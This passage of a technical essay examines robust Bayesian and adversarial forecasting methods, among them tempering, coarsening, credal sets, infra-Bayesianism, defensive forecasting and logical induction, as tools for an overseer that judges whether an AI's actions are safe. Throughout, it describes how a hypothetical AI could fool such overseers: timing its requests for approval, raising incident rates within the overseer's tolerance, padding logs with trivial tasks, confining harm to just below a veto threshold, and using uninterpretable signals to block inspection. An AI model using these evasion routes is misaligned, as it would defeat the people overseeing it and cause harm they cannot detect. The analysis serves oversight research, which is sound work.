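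$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_\eta(\cdot \mid z_1,\ldots,z_{i-1})}\left[-\ln P(z_i \mid h)\right]$$

Taking the average outside the logarithm matters because taking it inside would score the mixture instead, and a mixture of bad hypotheses can have a low log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found that scoring the mixture tends to select a power close to 1, which is almost the same as ordinary Bayes and so doesn't fix the problem. In one version of their regression experiment, SafeBayes selected a power of about 0.4 from 100 data points and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayes.

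Grünwald proved that, for independent data, the SafeBayes posterior averaged over all sample sizes so far concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. This result requires a prior that puts enough weight near that hypothesis and a fixed bound on the ratio of the probabilities that any two hypotheses assign to an observation.

The theorem repairs a failure to find the closest hypothesis, but this doesn't help if that hypothesis is wrong about what matters. In the earlier disaster example, any fixed power still leads to hypothesis A, which understated the disaster rate a hundredfold, instead of B, which had it right. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved more generally that once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, changing a fixed power has almost no effect on the posterior's predictions.

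A fixed power also only delays false confidence in the two-coin example, where the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 40% and 60% heads. With a power of 0.1, heads must lead tails by 120 instead of 12 to produce odds of 130 to one. Someone who can choose when to stop can still reach those odds, but it takes about a hundred times as many flips. SafeBayes gives no reason to lower the power here, because both hypotheses predict the next flip equally badly on average.

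Tempering also weakens the log-loss bound. The mixture's loss can now exceed that of a hypothesis with prior weight $w$ by at most $\ln(1/w)/\eta$. For a weight of one in a million and a power $\eta$ of 0.4, that is 34.5 nats instead of 13.8.

### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that the hypotheses describe a clean dataset $X$ that nobody sees, and that the recorded data $x$ are a slightly corrupted copy. They therefore ask how likely each hypothesis is to generate data close to the record, rather than the record itself:

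$$P(h \mid d(X,x) < R) \propto P(h)\,P(d(X,x) < R \mid h)$$

The distance $d$ can be the KL divergence between the frequencies in the two datasets. $R$ is the unknown size of the corruption, to which they give an exponential prior with mean $1/\tau$. The result is then approximately a tempered posterior with the power

$$\frac{1}{1 + n/\tau}$$

With a tolerance parameter $\tau$ of 100 and 10,000 observations, the power is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the data count as about 99 observations. They never count as more than 100, however many arrive.

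To choose $\tau$, the designers need to judge how large the corruption might be. For a fair coin, a shift of $\varepsilon$ in the frequency of heads corresponds to $\tau = 1/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Setting $\tau$ to 100 therefore allows for a shift of about seven percentage points, and setting it to 1,250 allows for a shift of two.

Miller and Dunson use the second value to test whether a coin is fair, with a prior of 50% on "fair" and the rest spread evenly over all biases. If 51% of the recorded flips are heads, ordinary Bayes typically gives "fair" a probability below one in a million after 100,000 flips, but the coarsened posterior probability levels off at about 96%. If 56% are heads, the coarsened posterior probability of "fair" is about 0.3%. In another test, each value in a series depended on the previous four, plus a small regular wave that no model in the class could represent. With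 enough data, ordinary Bayes favoured models with far more than four earlier values. With 10,000 observations, the coarsened posterior favoured four for any $\tau$ between 100 and 1,200.

Coarsening also makes verdicts less sensitive to chance variation in the data. In the earlier example, the script's 50% warning rate was halfway between the rates the overseer expected from sound and faulty scripts. After 10,000 runs, coarsening with $\tau = 100$ cuts the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the odds from about 40 to 0.4, so the odds typically stay within a factor of 1.5 of where they started.

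Coarsening doesn't stop an AI that reports every run but chooses when to ask for a ruling. Such an AI is certain to get approval under Bayes' rule and still gets it about 90% of the time with coarsening, because a little early luck is enough and coarsening hardly affects the first few dozen runs. If the overseer also refuses to rule before 10,000 runs, the figure drops to about 5%, whichever later moment the AI picks.

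Robust versions of Bayes' rule prevent the overseer from telling apart two rates that are close together. For example, if an AI causes incidents in 12% of its actions and the overseer starts with even odds between 12% and 10%, the overseer can't learn which rate is correct.

| Actions | Power with $\tau$ = 100 | Effective number | Typical ordinary odds for 12% | Typical coarsened odds for 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
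| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.2 to one | 1.1 to one |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 91 | 8 to one | 1.2 to one |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99 | 1.4 billion to one | 1.2 to one |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 99.99 | $10^{913}$ to one | 1.2 to one |

The coarsened posterior behaves this way by design. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026), a power must shrink more slowly than $1/n$ for the posterior to narrow in the usual way, and coarsening's power shrinks at the rate $1/n$. In the paper's simulations, the power that SafeBayes selected appeared to approach a constant instead. Miller and Dunson concede that coarsened posteriors can be considerably wider than necessary.

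Coarsening might work better with a cautious guardrail than with an average. In the disaster example, ordinary Bayes soon drives B's probability below any practical threshold. With coarsening at $\tau = 100$ and even starting odds, B's probability levels off at about 0.4%, so B would still count in a guardrail with a threshold of 0.3%. The guarantee for a true hypothesis also survives, because raising the likelihood to a power below one never pushes that hypothesis's posterior below both its prior and its ordinary posterior. But overcautious false theories would also stay above the threshold longer, so the guardrail would block more harmless actions.

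### Limiting what one observation can do

Raising the likelihood to a small power makes no difference when a hypothesis gave the data a probability of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If the "unsafe" hypothesis rules out a pressure reading of 417, one such reading still eliminates it. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) traces this fragility to Bayes' rule's reliance on KL divergence, which has no upper limit.

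Generalized Bayes replaces the log-likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, proposed the update

$$P_\ell(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h, z_i)\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that measures how badly $h$ fits an observation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the data. Log loss with $\lambda = 1$ gives Bayes' rule. The designers can instead choose a loss that suits the overseer's task. Counting wrong guesses, for example, finds the good classifier in Grünwald and Langford's problem.

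They can also choose a loss that limits the influence of each observation. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) describes a posterior as globally bias-robust if there is a uniform limit on how fast its density changes as one adds a small amount of contamination at any single value. One popular family of losses comes from the density power divergence. For outcomes on a list, one member is

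$$\ell(h, x) = -2\sqrt{P(x \mid h)} + \tfrac{2}{3}\sum_y P(y \mid h)^{3/2}$$

The robust loss still has its lowest expected value at the true distribution, but it stays finite when $P(x \mid h)$ is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a reading of 417 shifts the odds against the "unsafe" hypothesis by only about 6%.

For an overseer, though, the most influential observation may be the disaster it most needs to learn from. Under the bounded loss, a disaster multiplies the odds in favour of B by only 1.28, compared with 100 under Bayes' rule. Two clean actions are then more than enough to offset it, rather than about fifteen. An AI that avoids warnings could cause a disaster in two actions out of five, and the overseer would still become increasingly certain that disasters happen once in 10,000. Statisticians who remove the effect of outliers usually assume they are mistakes, but it is dangerous for an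 overseer to assume this about harm.

The loss also has no natural scale. As Jewson explains, multiplying it by a constant doesn't change which hypothesis fits best, but it does change how concentrated the posterior is. A veto at "5% probability of harm" therefore means little until someone has calibrated the multiplier $\lambda$, and most calibration methods are designed to give accurate error margins in repeated samples, not accurate probabilities of disaster.

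### Scoring the mixture

Tempering and generalized Bayes still look for one best hypothesis. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, look for the best mixture instead. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over hypotheses that minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln P(z_i \mid h)\right] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}{n}$$

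where $P$ in the last term is the prior. As $n$ grows, that term fades, and $Q$ usually collapses onto a single hypothesis. A predictively oriented posterior moves the average inside the logarithm:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[P(z_i \mid h)\right] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}{n}$$

It collapses onto the best single hypothesis only if no mixture predicts better. In the two-coin example, it settles on equal weights and so correctly predicts 50% heads.

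McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, if some mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than any single one, then this method predicts strictly better than ordinary or generalized Bayes given enough independent data. If one hypothesis is true, the methods end up predicting almost equally well. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, ordinary Bayes was systematically overconfident in its widest prediction intervals, and the new method's intervals were far more accurate. On 5,988 professional golf putts, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one effect of distance on success, while the new posterior had two peaks, which may reflect two groups of golfers.

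In the disaster example, the new method also gives the best estimate, though it is still too low. These are the long-run values if the two hypotheses start with equal weight:

| Method | Weight on B | Estimated chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Bayes, or any fixed power | 0% | one in 10,000 |
| the bounded loss above | 0% | one in 10,000 |
| coarsening with $\tau$ = 100 | 0.4% | one in 7,300 |
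| predictively oriented posterior | 19% | one in 500 |
| truth | – | one in 100 |

An AI can exploit the remaining error. If it avoids warnings and causes a disaster in one action out of twenty, the last method's estimate stays near one in 500.

The weights also change meaning, roughly describing the share of the data that each hypothesis explains best rather than the probability that it is true. If a script's warning rate is halfway between those of "sound" and "faulty", equal weights predict its warnings correctly and put its chance of destroying records at 20.5%. But the warnings don't show that its chance of destroying records is also halfway between the two.

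The posterior is also hard to compute. It has no simple rule for updating when one more observation arrives, and the original sampling method is slow and needs careful tuning. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation that works with many more standard sampling methods. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to a flexible class of models for unknown functions, and *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) applies a similar idea to models whose basic form is wrong.

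### Can an adversary work within the tolerance?

An AI that knows $\tau$ can exploit the overseer's tolerance for small shifts. If $\tau$ is 100, the AI can raise its incident rate from 10% to 12%, and the overseer's odds in favour of the higher rate will never settle above about 1.2 to one. Over a million actions, that is 20,000 extra incidents. The exponential prior on $R$ suits accidental corruption of unknown size, but an adversary can choose the size that benefits it most. The designers could run ordinary Bayes alongside to catch small shifts, but then harmless corruption would set off alarms too.

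Coarsening makes some attacks harder, because the effect of an observation depends on its share of the record. With 1% noise mixed into the "unsafe" hypothesis, three readings of the value 417 shifted the odds by a factor of a million under Bayes' rule. With $\tau$ at 100 and a long record, 417 would have to make up 3% of all readings to produce the same shift. This is little protection against an adversary that needs to alter only a small share of the data, and Naveiro and colleagues reversed a standard Bayesian decision by removing under 1% of the data. Raising the likelihood to a power below one flattens it but leaves its peak in the same place, so this would probably do little against an attack that moves the peak.

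SafeBayes has no fixed tolerance for an AI to discover, but an AI that controls the data can influence the power to which the algorithm raises the likelihood. The easy data points in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment led the algorithm to select a power of 0.4. An AI that filled its log with trivial tasks might lower the power similarly, and the overseer would then learn more slowly from the tasks that matter.

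No choice of power, tolerance or loss helps if two hypotheses make the same predictions about all the data and disagree only about the decision. The "occurred" and "recorded" theories of harm are an example, as long as the recording works. The data also can't separate a malign hypothesis from the direct one until the malign one makes a false prediction, and coarsening then reduces the penalty for it. If the malign hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million and the direct hypothesis predicts it with certainty, Bayes' rule divides the malign one's odds by a million. After 10,000 observations with $\tau$ at 100, coarsening divides them by only about 1.15, so the malign hypothesis could mislead the overseer again almost at once.

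## What do methods built for an adversarial world offer?

Tempering and coarsening allow for data or models that are slightly wrong by accident. Two other bodies of theory assume that an opponent may choose what happens next. In the first, the overseer plans for the worst probability distribution in a set. The second studies forecasts whose errors average out on every possible sequence of events, including one that an AI designs to defeat the forecaster.

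### Planning for the worst distribution in a set

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses in place of a single one. The agent finds the lowest expected reward that each action has under any distribution in the set $\mathcal{C}$, and takes the action for which this figure is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour more highly if the ball comes from the known urn. No single prior explains this, because under any prior the values of the two bets on an urn add up to $100. But if the credal set for the unknown urn allows any chance of red from 40% to 60%, the rule values each bet on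 that urn at $40, compared with $50 for the known urn. An agent that picks its colour by tossing a fair coin expects $50 whatever the urn contains, so randomizing can improve the worst case.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an opponent, Omega, that exploits an agent with a single prior. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". It knows the answers and can predict what Bob, a Bayesian, would say to each question. It asks him one of them, and he can bet on an answer or refuse. If he bets, he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

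Bob thinks Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether he will be right. He therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so he bets. But he would be right about both questions only one time in four, and the rest of the time Omega can ask one he gets wrong. His true expectation is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475. Ingrid's credal set includes every rule by which Omega might choose the question.

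| Action | Expected gain under Bob's prior | Worst expected gain in Ingrid's set |
|---|---|---|
| bet | +$0.05 | −$0.475 |
| refuse | $0 | $0 |

Ingrid refuses the bet without having to guess which rule Omega uses. A Bayesian who had thought of Omega's trick would also refuse, and Bob might learn to refuse after losing enough bets, if his prior included the trick. An AI that chooses which of its scripts to submit to an overseer is in Omega's position.

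### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of learning based on credal sets. Each hypothesis constrains part of the world and leaves the rest to an adversary.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights at two intersections. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips on one road, and the average number that residents of a neighbourhood make to the beach and the cinema combined. It doesn't specify how the combined trips divide between the two, which may change from day to day with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The algorithm learns the two averages and looks for settings that keep waiting times low under the worst division.

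An overseer might similarly hypothesize that at most 1% of actions in an isolated test environment cause harm, whatever the AI is trying to do, which requires no model of the AI. Realizability becomes a much weaker assumption, since the hypothesis class needs to contain only a true constraint, not a complete description of the world. The constraint "anything can happen" is always true but guarantees nothing, so the benefit depends on how strong the true constraints in the class are.

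In each round of the learning problem, the learner picks an option $x_t$. The adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

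Kosoy (2024) gave an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for certain classes of linear hypotheses, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on the average shortfall tenfold. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) reduced the bound's dependence on the number of unknown quantities from quadratic to linear. They also proved a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for agents that act over many steps in a changing environment, provided that the environment resets after each episode. The previous bound for that problem grew as $T^{2/3}$, so a hundred times as many episodes cut the bound on the average shortfall by a factor of only about 4.6.

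These bounds ignore computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with roughly $\sqrt{T}$ regret for one linear case. It also shows that several small generalizations of that case are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

The learning algorithms are less cautious than the decision rule suggests. A simpler algorithm by Kosoy and Pathak maintains a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible. The region starts small and grows only when an observed average falls outside it. The algorithm then picks the option with the best worst case inside the region, so it largely assumes that the adversary can't do anything it hasn't already done. An AI could behave well for years and then misbehave in a way that was always open to it. The proof bounds the number of such surprises, and therefore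 the average loss they cause, but an overseer may be unable to tolerate even one.

### How the weights change

Bayes' rule can't reweight these hypotheses, because a credal set doesn't give an outcome a single probability. Appel and Kosoy use a different rule, which they describe as a betting market. Let $M$ be the current forecast, and let $\mu$ be the distribution closest to $M$ among those the hypothesis allows. After outcome $y$, the hypothesis's weight is multiplied by

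$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(y)}{M(y)}} + D^2(M,\mu)$$

where $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

Suppose the forecast gives harm a 30% chance, and a hypothesis allows at most 10%. The squared distance is 0.033. If harm occurs, the hypothesis keeps 61% of its weight; otherwise, its weight grows by 17%. If the true rate of harm is 10%, its weight grows by about 11% per round on average. The weight of a hypothesis that allows a 30% rate doesn't change either way, because $\mu$ and $M$ are identical.

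The algorithm chooses each forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying from what the true hypothesis allows, that hypothesis's bettor would end up with more money than the market contains, which is impossible. With a million hypotheses, the squared distances between the forecasts and what the true hypothesis allows add up to at most about 17.5 with 95% probability, however many rounds there are. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary hypotheses.

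A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. If the hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is 0.1 too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate rewards.

### When evidence widens the uncertainty

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, study an odd effect this can have, called dilation, in which the bounds on an event's probability widen no matter which result the agent observes.

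Suppose an overseer knows that a script has exactly a 20% chance of being faulty. The AI then shows it a red or green light. Either red means faulty and green means sound, or the reverse, and the overseer's credal set includes every probability that the first code is in use. Whichever color it sees, the chance of a fault could now be anything from 0% to 100%.

Suppose approving a sound script is worth 1, approving a faulty one −2, and a veto 0. Before looking at the light, the overseer values approval at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it would approve. After seeing either colour, its worst-case value for approval is −2, so it vetoes. It would therefore give up some value to avoid looking. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian theorem that free information is worth having before a decision.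 An AI that wanted to block an inspection or a repair could exploit this by flashing a light that nobody can interpret. More data need not help, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also occurs in the large-sample limit in some robust Bayesian models.

The wider range is not unreasonable in itself, because the overseer doesn't know what a red light means. But reacting to that range separately in each case produces a bad overall plan.

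| Plan | Value if red means faulty | Value if green means faulty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve on either colour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| approve only on red | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| approve only on green | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| never approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by accounting for the case that didn't happen. When the light is red, the overseer keeps the part of each distribution that concerns red, without rescaling it, and adds the value it expected from its plan for green. If it planned to approve on green, then approving on red scores 0.4 under either code, while vetoing on red scores −0.4 if green means faulty. It therefore approves, as the best plan required. But its beliefs now depend on its values and on what it would have done on green, so designers can no longer read off a simple probability that the script is faulty.

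### How large should the set be?

If the credal set for the unknown urn allows every proportion of red balls, a bet on either colour is worth nothing. Similarly, if an overseer's set allows for total disaster after every action, all actions have the same worst case and the rule ranks them equally. A narrower set makes the overseer more useful but may exclude the truth, and the theory of credal sets doesn't specify how narrow it should be. Designers face the same trade-off when they choose the amount of contamination in a sensitivity analysis or the threshold of Bengio's guardrail.

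Learning helps, because an infra-Bayesian agent can begin with many possible sets and find out which ones hold. But Kosoy acknowledges that infra-Bayesian regret is a weaker standard than the usual one. If the true hypothesis guarantees that a service will work 60% of the time, a learner that achieves 60% has no regret, even if another option would have achieved 95% under the conditions that occurred. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. A narrower constraint therefore raises the standard, provided that it is true and the hypothesis class includes it.

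### Can an opponent make any forecaster wrong?

The other approach is to require good performance on every sequence of events. A common standard is calibration, which means that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian is certain its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose a weather forecaster has announced a median temperature every day, and 80% of the actual temperatures have been higher. A forecaster who follows the laws of probability must dismiss this as bad luck, however long it goes on. Dawid argued that correcting the forecasts for their past record would be incoherent, since the forecaster's prior already determines how to respond to that record. He doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes.

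*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecasting rule is calibrated in every possible world. If the probability of rain is $x$ + 50% whenever the forecast $x$ is at most 50%, and 100% − $x$ whenever the forecast is higher, then no forecast matches how often it rains. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

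Dawid's reply removed chance from the argument by supposing that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the same rule that defeated Belot's snow forecaster. This rule defeats any deterministic method, Bayesian or not, if the opponent can compute the forecast before acting.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that randomizes can bring its forecasts and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. One way is to keep a running total of the errors at each possible forecast, such as each whole-percentage chance of rain. It can't have rained less often than forecast at 0%, or more often than forecast at 100%. So either some forecast has been exactly right so far, or two neighbouring forecasts have opposite errors, such as too much rain at 50% and too little at 51%. In the second case, the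 forecaster chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the past errors cancel. The opponent then can't count on making both errors worse.

Even if the opponent knows everything except the result of the random draw, the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that this rate is the best possible in general. Keeping the draw secret is a serious restriction for an overseer, because an AI that can still change its behaviour after it reads the verdict may already know the draw. The overseer therefore has to make the AI commit to an exact action before revealing the verdict.

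### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Defensive forecasting gives a deterministic guarantee that holds even if the opponent sees each forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as a kind of bookkeeping, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast to correct for earlier errors rather than to express a view about the future.

Suppose the only requirement is that the average forecast match the frequency of harm. A forecaster can meet it by saying 100% whenever the number of harmful days so far exceeds the sum of its forecasts, and 0% otherwise. Its first forecast is 0%, and from then on it predicts that each day will be like the day before. After $T$ days, the average forecast and the frequency of harm differ by at most $1/T$. If an opponent alternates harmful and harmless days, starting with a harmful one, every forecast is completely wrong,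 but the requirement is still met.

The general method comes from Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*. They imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Before each forecast $p$, the sceptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for every value that $p$ could take, and then gains $S(p)(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

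- If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, it announces that $p$, and the sceptic bets nothing.
- If $S$ is always positive, it announces 100%, and a bet on the event can't win.
- If $S$ is always negative, it announces 0%, and a bet against the event can't win.

Any statistical test that can be written as a continuous betting strategy therefore yields a forecasting method that passes it. For calibration, the stake at $p$ is the sum of past errors, with more weight on errors at forecasts close to $p$. A computer can quickly find a forecast $p$ where the stake is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. After 10,000 forecasts, the average error is at most 1.4 percentage points on every test in a large class of smooth tests, whatever the opponent did.

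This is consistent with Dawid's counterexample. Against an opponent that makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the defensive forecasts settle very close to 50%, some just below and some just above, and it rains about half the time. As Vovk and his coauthors explain, nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision can detect anything wrong.

An overseer with a veto threshold does read forecasts with unlimited precision at the threshold. Suppose it vetoes any action it gives at least a 5% chance of harm, and an AI causes harm exactly when the forecast is below 5%. Even if the overseer somehow learns what the vetoed actions would have done, its forecasts settle near 5%, with about one in twenty just below. The forecasts are smoothly calibrated, yet every action the overseer approves causes harm. Perdomo and Recht show how to obtain ordinary calibration by rounding the forecasts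 at random. If the AI has to decide whether to cause harm before the overseer randomly rounds 5% to either 4% or 6%, it can't confine harm to the actions rounded to 4%, so only about 5% of the approved actions are harmful.

### What calibration leaves out

An overseer that gives every script a 20% chance of being faulty is calibrated if one in five is faulty, but it cannot tell which ones. Foster and Hart therefore distinguish calibration from expertise in *Calibeating*. The Brier score, a standard measure of squared error, is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. A forecaster can always make the calibration score small. The refinement score measures how well the forecasts sort events into more and less likely groups, which takes knowledge.

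Some guarantees are even easier to satisfy without knowledge. Suppose the designers want a limit on damage that holds 90% of the time. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that meets this requirement without using any data. In effect, it sets an enormous limit on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

Calibration is still useful to someone who makes decisions. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee about regret for every bounded utility function. In the long run, someone who acts as if calibrated forecasts were true probabilities will do at least about as well as they would with any other fixed rule for responding to those forecasts. The theorem doesn't cover unbounded losses.

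They also describe a simple way to correct an existing forecaster without losing its expertise. The correction replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. If a Bayesian overseer says 4%, and 12% of the actions it previously rated at 4% caused harm, the corrected forecast is 12%. Dawid would call this incoherent if the overseer did it to its own forecasts, but the designers can do it from outside. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* extends recalibration to outcomes with many categories or a bounded numerical range. An AI can still exploit the delay, because the correction only begins to work after harm has occurred.

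### Traders with limited computing power

Demski's adversary misled a Bayesian by choosing which theorems to prove to it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, applies the idea of unbeatable betting odds to mathematics. A logical inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in every mathematical statement, and each share pays $1 if the statement is true. It revises the prices every day as a separate process proves more theorems.

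The traders are programs whose daily running time is at most polynomial in the number of days so far. A trader exploits the market if, across the outcomes not yet disproved, its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. The paper's algorithm goes through a list of all the traders, gives each a limited budget, and finds prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. As in defensive forecasting, such prices can be found because the trades must vary continuously with the prices.

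Many good habits of reasoning follow from this one condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time method can find, a trader could use it to make money forever, so the prices must eventually reflect it. For example, nobody can quickly compute very distant digits of π, and if no trader can find a pattern in them, the price of "this digit is a 7" should approach 10 cents.

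The same argument protects against misleading proofs. If a statement's price kept swinging between below 30 cents and above 70 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and earn at least 40 cents per share on every swing. So the swings must eventually stop, whatever order the proofs arrive in.

But "eventually" may be very late, because the theorem gives no useful limit on how long the prices can be wrong. The algorithm also needs far more computing time than the traders it resists. A practical version could at best resist traders weaker than itself, but an overseer may face a stronger AI.

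### Feedback, baselines and irreversible harm

All these methods learn from outcomes, but an overseer often doesn't see them, either because it vetoed the action or because its sensors missed the harm. Its forecasts can then be perfectly calibrated for recorded harm but badly wrong about real harm. This is a particular problem for infra-Bayesian learners, which Kosoy found need to see more about the outcome than the reward alone.

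Regret guarantees are also relative. Perdomo and Recht show how to combine the forecasts of $N$ experts so that the total squared error on any sequence exceeds the best expert's by at most half the natural logarithm of $N$, which is 6.9 for a million experts. For log loss, the excess is at most ln $N$, which a Bayes mixture with equal weights already achieves. Neither guarantee ensures that the best expert is accurate, so if every expert overlooks a slow form of sabotage, the combined forecast may overlook it too.

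Most of these guarantees concern totals or averages, so they suit harms that one can make up for later. If regret after 10,000 decisions is at most $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the bound allows 100 catastrophes. Counting each one as a loss of a million doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss.

The infra-Bayesian bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the true hypothesis holds in every round, whatever has happened before. If one bad action could destroy a hospital's records forever, a hypothesis that remained true afterwards could guarantee only what is achievable without the records. The guaranteed value $V^*$ would be low, and an agent that destroyed the records on the first day might have no regret. Starting each episode afresh removes the difficulty from the mathematics, but a hospital can't restore destroyed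 records. To prevent the first such loss, the overseer has to rely on what its designers built into its hypotheses, or on a person it can ask before it approves the action.
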